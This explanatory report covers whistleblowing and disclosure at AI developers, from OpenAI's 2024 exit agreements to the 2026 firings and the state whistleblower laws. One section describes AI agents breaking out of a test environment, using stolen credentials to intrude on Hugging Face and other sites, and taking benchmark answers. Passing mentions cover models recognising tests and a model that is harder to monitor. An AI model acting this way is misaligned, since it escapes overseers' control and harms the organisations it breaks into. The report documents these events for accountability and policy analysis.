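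If Kokotajlo signed the release, he would keep equity that he valued at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the sum at about $2 million. If he refused, the paperwork indicated that he would lose all of it in 60 days. Refusing would free him to criticise OpenAI but not to say everything he knew, because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. His family would bear the entire cost, while most of the benefit of anything he said would go to other people. OpenAI was offering him only what he had already earned. He and his wife decided to give up the money.

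Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, had left the company that week. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products." Piper noted, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that outsiders were speculating about the departures partly because no former employee would discuss them.

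Altman apologised the next day and said he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, according to Business Insider. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company sweeping powers over employees' equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed exit documents containing the restrictive terms.

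On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. The company also dropped the clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

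### OpenAI's account

Quartz reported that OpenAI told CNBC it had never taken back vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. No known case contradicts this. But departing employees had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not carry out the threat, so it could still keep them quiet.

The company also said that it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its paperwork in April. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, doubts this because Lightcap signed a document with the old language as late as 29 April. OpenAI might have softened the terms for future leavers anyway, but there is no sign that it planned to release people who had already signed. It released them one day after Vox published the documents.

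Some of OpenAI's exit terms were normal. A lawyer who drafts such contracts told Mowshowitz that employees with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual and unacceptable.

The release also had gaps. Mowshowitz questioned whether a message to former staff was legally binding, and pointed out that OpenAI could still exclude critics from share sales. In July, five senators asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company would remove other terms it could use to punish critics. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity and did not address the share sales. Bullock and Arnold observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that one company's commitment did not stop other developers from writing the same contract. Citing private information, a commentator alleged that Anthropic had offered at least one employee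 money for a similar secret promise, though without threatening vested equity.

### The letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They argued that developers know much more about the risks of their systems than governments do and have only weak obligations to share it. They added that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks break no law. The letter asked developers to make four commitments:

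1. They would not use non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, or punish critics through their equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Until an adequate anonymous process existed, staff would be free to go to the public.

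The fourth request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that it would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, which could be dangerous in itself. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings (*OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post that reproduces his reply). The signers accepted that people should use internal processes first, but they thought no adequate process existed yet. Their request would therefore have allowed public disclosure immediately, so Achiam's worry was reasonable.

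The case for some outside route was also strong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that April, said the company had given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. By his account, OpenAI later told him that the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said it had fired him for leaking information.

Casey Newton's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in Platformer, instead criticized the signers for giving few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that Microsoft had tested an unreleased OpenAI model in India without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft disputed this at the time, and readers had no document to check the claim against. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had signed to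 support a right to warn, not because he had anything to warn about.

One or more OpenAI whistleblowers had meanwhile turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. They filed their complaint in June and wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the Washington Post, which reported it on 13 July. According to their lawyers' press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

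- made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before employees gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- kept agreements confidential even when those agreements broke securities law;
- made employees give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect OpenAI's contracts, fine the company and make it tell staff about their rights. OpenAI replied that its policy already protected reports to any government agency, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The complaint cannot have caused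 the May release, which came before it, but it did give Congress a narrower legal question than whether AI was dangerous. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and for records of every employee request since 2023 to speak to federal authorities.

### Publishing the policies

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The three-page document promised no retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and listed several places to take them, including an anonymous hotline. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, before the scandal over its exit agreements, so the hotline was not a response to it.

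OpenAI's policy was better suited to reports of fraud or harassment than to the dangers described in the right-to-warn letter. It treated an AI safety concern as possible misconduct if the concern involved a breach of law or company policy (OpenAI, 2024). Complaints about launches or strategy went to the teams responsible for those decisions, so an employee who thought a lawful launch was reckless might have had to complain to the people planning it.

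OpenAI (2026) replaced the policy on 12 January 2026 with a 13-page version that covers AI safety concerns as a separate category, even when no one has broken a rule. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30. Employees may also report to Congress or a regulator without telling the company first.

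The advice group AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations for its policy on raising concerns. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the revised policy at least partly addressed eight of them. It still found no appeals process and no clear way to enforce the promise against retaliation. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. California's new AI law, SB 53, probably influenced the revision at least as much as the recommendations did, since the revised policy refers to the law directly.

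OpenAI has largely met the 2024 letter's first request and partly met the second, although its anonymous hotline does not lead to an independent outside organisation. It has not accepted the fourth, and its 2026 policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The main exception is in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires protection for public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

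Other developers were slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, AIWI and a coalition of more than 30 organisations and academics began a campaign for companies to publish these policies, and then data on the number and outcomes of the reports they receive. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) reports that five of the six companies AIWI tracked had published nothing when the campaign launched. One insider had told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that an unnamed company sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

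That November, Anthropic and xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic published its policy soon afterwards, more than a year after OpenAI. The policy covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company has promised for more capable models. Koch welcomed the fact that no scandal had forced Anthropic to publish, though SB 53 had become law that September and the campaign had been under way for months. In late January 2026, AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as unpublished. When AIWI compiled the table in its *AI Companies*, none of the six companies had published data on outcomes, and without such data outsiders can't tell whether the policies work.

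### Why the contract changed first

OpenAI dropped the clause within a week, mainly because it had no good defence and little to lose. Vox had documents signed by executives, so nobody had to rely on Kokotajlo's word. Readers didn't need to understand AI to see why threatening to take back earned pay was wrong. Current employees had a personal stake because they would all leave one day, and many held valuable equity. If OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, as it said, giving up the power to do so cost it no money. Google and Yahoo had quickly encrypted their internal links after the Snowden disclosures for similar reasons.

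Slowing a launch or giving researchers more computing power is much more expensive, and reasonable people disagree about how much caution is enough. The evidence on whether OpenAI became more careful is mostly discouraging, but it comes largely from critics. In July 2024 the Washington Post quoted employees who said the company had "squeezed" safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, by Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August. The departures don't prove that safety work got worse, since OpenAI could have hired replacements or moved the work to other teams.

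OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety would be a better test. It originally made the promise to the superalignment team, which never received that share, according to a Fortune report that Mowshowitz cites. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that, after the team broke up, Kwon told senators the company would honour the promise over several years. Spreading the computing power over several years and all safety-related research made the promise harder to check, and outsiders would need the company's own figures to check it.

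William Saunders, another signer of the letter, told a Senate subcommittee that September that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His allegation was much more specific than anything in the letter, and the company could fix such a weakness without slowing its research. But *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) contains no internal records, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security, so the public might never find out if his testimony led OpenAI to fix the problem.

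## Resignations and firings at AI developers in 2026

OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements because journalists had the signed paperwork. The best-known insiders of 2026 offered warnings but very few documents. Much of the hard evidence about AI developers that year came instead from break-ins by the developers' own agents, AI systems that can work on a task by themselves for a long time. Legislators and regulators could react to both the warnings and the break-ins, so separating their effects takes some care.

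### Disputes before the summer

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January after a leave of absence. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She called the allegation "absolutely false." The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, also reported that she had criticised ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which would allow sexual content. Landymore called the dismissal "shady" in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

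The timing of Beiermeister's dismissal doesn't show whether her objection caused it. A safety executive's job includes objecting to products, so a dismissal for almost any reason is likely to follow an objection. An employer can also have a genuine complaint about someone it is glad to lose. She seems to have objected inside the company, so her case is evidence about how OpenAI treats internal dissent, not about disclosure.

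In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, a competitor that had refused to let the US military use its models for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and the signers asked their executives to keep refusing both uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signers. More than 450 people had soon signed, almost 400 of them at Google, according to Engadget.

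Google signed a Pentagon deal despite an internal attempt to stop it by Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner had sent the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and he says Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He described this in a July essay about why he had left, and again to New York City Council in October (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). The deal may still have included some limits that the petitioners wanted.

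### Break-ins by AI agents

In July, OpenAI was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a cybersecurity benchmark, a set of problems with known answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models broke out of the closed test environment and found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the benchmark.

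Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. By the time OpenAI realised, days later, that its own test was responsible, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Koch and two co-authors point out that OpenAI published its account only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the incident had crossed that threshold.

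Other incidents followed. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, and the company disclosed this only after independent researchers had found out. Koch and co-authors say OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, says it had reportedly known for months. By late September, the known incidents also involved an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. OpenAI had begun reviewing its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about what it called "misaligned agent activity." Sam Altman, its chief executive, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Anthropic also had a breakout, and the two companies announced theirs about a week apart.

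In these accounts, victims and outside researchers, rather than employees, exposed OpenAI's incidents. This differs from the surveillance cases, where a Verizon customer had no way of noticing that the NSA was collecting phone records. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, but the victim still can't see how long the developer has known about the problem or how many similar incidents it has found. An insider could answer those questions, but so far outsiders have mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own review.

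The Hugging Face incident also set off the year's largest employee petition. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. It had 1,324 signers, according to Willison (2026). They worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The petition did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

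Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A petition that a chief executive signs is closer to lobbying than to dissent, and this one revealed no internal information. It does help date the change in the companies' position. The day after it was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Executives were already talking about a slowdown six weeks before the resignation that many people remember as the start of the debate.

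### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

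*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024, as calculated by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The view counts show that far more people came across this warning than any earlier one of its kind, but they are a poor measure of influence because they include people who scrolled past and people who thought Coxon was wrong.

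Coxon warned of future risks but released no internal records. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was concerned that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less informative.

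His argument was more careful than the phrase "gambling with our lives" suggests. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) explains that he did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under. He believed researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

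Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. This made it harder to accuse him of talking up the technology to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, he gave up money he had not yet earned, and there are no reports that anyone at Anthropic threatened him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote the day after the warning that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend. He considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

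Anthropic had issued no corporate response by 9 September. According to paddo, Amodei then replied that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disputed, but that his plan was for Anthropic to keep building. This agreement greatly weakened the warning. In 2024 Altman had to explain a contract clause he could not defend, and the obvious remedy was to drop it. Coxon, by contrast, had exposed no specific practice that Anthropic could abandon, so Amodei could agree with most of what Coxon said and carry on.

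The Next Web points out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate of something unprecedented, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Newport found Coxon's claims less shocking than the replies, because Hubinger was describing a risk of mass death that his own employer was helping to create. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

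Others noted that the message was old. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why it spread when so many similar ones had not. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic earlier in the year, wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, and Gizmodo mocked the letter for its vagueness. Coxon was clearer about the danger and about whom he blamed, but timing probably helped him more. He warned about loss of control only weeks after two developers had admitted losing control of their agents, so readers already had some evidence that it could happen.

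### The hearing in New York

The New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI, questioned Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo on 5 October. Coxon testified voluntarily, and the other two appeared remotely under subpoena. It was the first hearing since 2022 to bring together all 51 council members.

Most of the testimony consisted of forecasts. Coxon thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Kokotajlo said the developers' ability to spot misaligned AI was poor and getting worse. Coxon's most useful statement was probably that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully, because he had seen this himself and an auditor could verify it.

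OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the New York City Council hearing only after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already agreed. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent nobody that day despite a subpoena, but testified later in October under threat of further legal action. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* quotes Menin calling its testimony "simply unacceptable." Like the Church Committee, the council could compel witnesses, and that power produced answers that a public accusation had not.

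Menin asked each company to put a number on the worst-case risk, and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that developers should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called the reply "flippant at best". Still, Dwyer publicly stated a demanding standard that critics can now quote back to OpenAI.

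One of the bills would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. Others would let people sue developers for some harms or require outside approval of certain AI systems before anyone uses them in the city. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes Menin crediting whistleblowers as the reason "the world learned of the potential dangers of AI." That is partly fair, since insiders had been the most prominent people warning about loss of control. But Hugging Face and outside researchers deserve the credit for revealing the incidents that had made the subject urgent.

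### The October firings

Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition adopted.

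OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The first reports alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bloomberg, cited by Nolan, some of that information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

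On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of a leak to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work, because they were trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

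Their accounts of why they lost their jobs differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR. By his account, the company gave him no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard walked him out.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company secrets and says that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies.
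- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded on 9 October, telling NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Its explanation is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard.

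The reasons the three researchers describe for their dismissals may be pretexts, as Balesni argues. Two of the researchers had worked on the most embarrassing incident in the company's history, and OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time for what sound like unrelated offences. But a single leak investigation could also turn up several unrelated breaches. There may also have been an honest disagreement about the rules. According to the letter, policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", and Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Korbak could have acted reasonably under unclear rules and still broken one.

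OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It is also unclear whether the company had tolerated the same conduct from other employees. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the information, since a description could reveal it, but it could identify the rules without describing the information. METR declined to comment. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI withheld judgement because he lacked the facts, though he doubted that any law protected contacts with private safety groups.

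It is not even clear whether Korbak and Balesni made a disclosure. They did if they went beyond their instructions, whatever their motives, but otherwise they were doing their jobs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. The researchers themselves made a slightly different complaint, that staff could no longer tell what the company allowed.

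That uncertainty could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. Both claims are hard to check. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

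The letter made three recommendations: OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts under clear rules. The research leader's memo "strongly" agreed with them, but it was easy to agree with at least the second without acting on it. Researchers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Koch and the co-authors note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own paper described as harder to monitor, two days after Pachocki had said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. They are not neutral, since Turner is one of those co-authors and the other two support whistleblowers, but the release and the paper are public.

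### What governments and companies did next

The causes in this table are judgements about which explanation fits best.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Best explanation | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations | Agent incidents | None |
| 9 September | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to pause AI development | Coxon's warning | None unless it passes |
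| Mid-September | Leading executives say that AI development must slow | Agent incidents and rivalry, with Coxon affecting the timing | None |
| September to November | Anthropic and OpenAI widen access for independent evaluators | A mixture of all three | Agreements with the evaluators |
| 29 September | White House accord | Agent incidents and commercial pressure | Voluntary |
| About 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Agent incidents | Can compel evidence |
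| About 1 October | California subpoenas OpenAI | Agent incidents | OpenAI must respond |
| October | New York City Council hearings and bills | Agent incidents, with insiders as witnesses | Can compel testimony, but the bills bind nobody yet |

Both companies first responded before Coxon resigned. They paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, as Huamani reports, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype that had taken part in the break-in and restricted access to it. These were quick, fairly easy changes to a practice that had visibly gone wrong.

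The break-ins would have justified California's subpoena even without a resignation, because Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating cybersecurity incidents and risks related to OpenAI's models. The FTC is examining safety practices at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its inquiry became public three weeks after Coxon accused both companies, so he may have influenced its scope. But it also came within days of the news that agents had targeted federal websites, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the hacks. These two inquiries have more legal force than anything else in the table, but they can only gather evidence until somebody brings a case.

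The clearest sign of Coxon's direct influence is that Sanders endorsed his concerns the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. However, Sanders had called for AI regulation before, and this was only a promise of a bill.

Days after Coxon's posts, Amodei, Altman and Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News. Given what Amodei and Altman had said in July, Coxon probably led them to say so more plainly or sooner than they otherwise would have. But a company that slowed down alone could still lose its place to a less cautious rival, the obstacle they had described in July. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look responsible to investors but also to keep pace with each other.

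Evaluator access is the most substantial change in the companies' conduct. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days to investigate, which critics thought was too little. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Altman called it "a great idea" to give evaluators the kind of access employees have, and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding access. The main argument for it was the break-ins, which had shown that a developer could miss what its own agents were doing. Altman probably made the promise that week because of Coxon's posts and Anthropic's example.

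Both companies then acted on these promises. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that the four groups publish independently, but that OpenAI sets the scope with them, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays. The three fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI did not. Their letter may have made it more awkward for OpenAI to back out, but Altman had made the promise almost four weeks before they wrote it.

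One of the four commitments in the White House accord of 29 September is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Koch and the co-authors regard it as self-policing. Trump has also dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", so insiders' warnings are unlikely to have persuaded him. The companies had their own reasons to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more outside evaluation, and a voluntary agreement might reduce the demand for a law. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

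## Which disclosures by AI employees are protected, and whether protection works

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 may have had no legal protection, whatever the company's real reasons for firing them. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. As LawAI explains, Congress has instead protected whistleblowers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but not in AI. An AI employee's report is a protected disclosure, meaning the employer may not punish them for it, only if it is covered by a state law, a federal law written for another purpose or, for some staff in Europe, an EU directive.

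### California

Most developers of the most capable models have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of its Labor Code matters more than any other state's law. It protects employees in every industry who report information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the law, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

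*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, quotes a clause that applies the section even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. The clause matters for safety researchers, who are paid to find risks. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that in states without such a clause, employers can argue that a researcher who reported a danger was merely doing their job.

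The main weakness of section 1102.5 is that many AI dangers are legal. Suppose a company's own tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. LawAI points out that an employee who told the government would have no protection under the section unless the release broke some law.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Since these are now legal duties, section 1102.5 protects any Californian employee who reports a breach of them.

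SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law. The conditions in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are strict:

- The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
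- In that incident, the model must help to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.
- The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who has both this kind of responsibility and the authority to investigate.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify under the law. Neither would a cyberattack of any size that a person directed, or a model that helped terrorists build conventional bombs. It is also unclear which employees the law covers. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. Employees who have to estimate a death toll and guess whether they are covered may well decide not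 to report.

The bill's whistleblower protections covered contractors until shortly before it passed. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the late changes, along with a cut in the maximum penalty for breaking the law from $10 million to $1 million. Developers often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour, so removing them excluded some of the people most likely to find a problem. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) looked into who had asked for the changes. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details. Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had objected strongly to the earlier protections.

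An employee who sues under SB 53 needs to show only that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law doesn't describe what an employee who wins should receive.

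The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company in SB 53's stricter tier. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, especially if the court counts lost equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They think courts would probably compensate for lost equity, but existing whistleblower laws don't mention it. Employees on work visas have a more urgent problem, because if they lose the job they may have to leave the country before the case is over.

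### Other laws in force

New York has a much simpler test. Its general whistleblower law protects employees and contractors in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A threat to one person can be enough. Employees can report to a manager or a public body, including Congress, but they must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois uses a similar standard. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and employees there will be able to report breaches of that duty.

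Federal securities law protects AI employees only if the problem they report involves investors. The SEC rule that the OpenAI whistleblowers cited in 2024 covers only reports of possible securities violations. Once a company lists its shares, as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to do in 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. If a listed developer hid a serious safety failure from investors, an employee could report the concealment as fraud, but the act would not protect a report of the danger alone.

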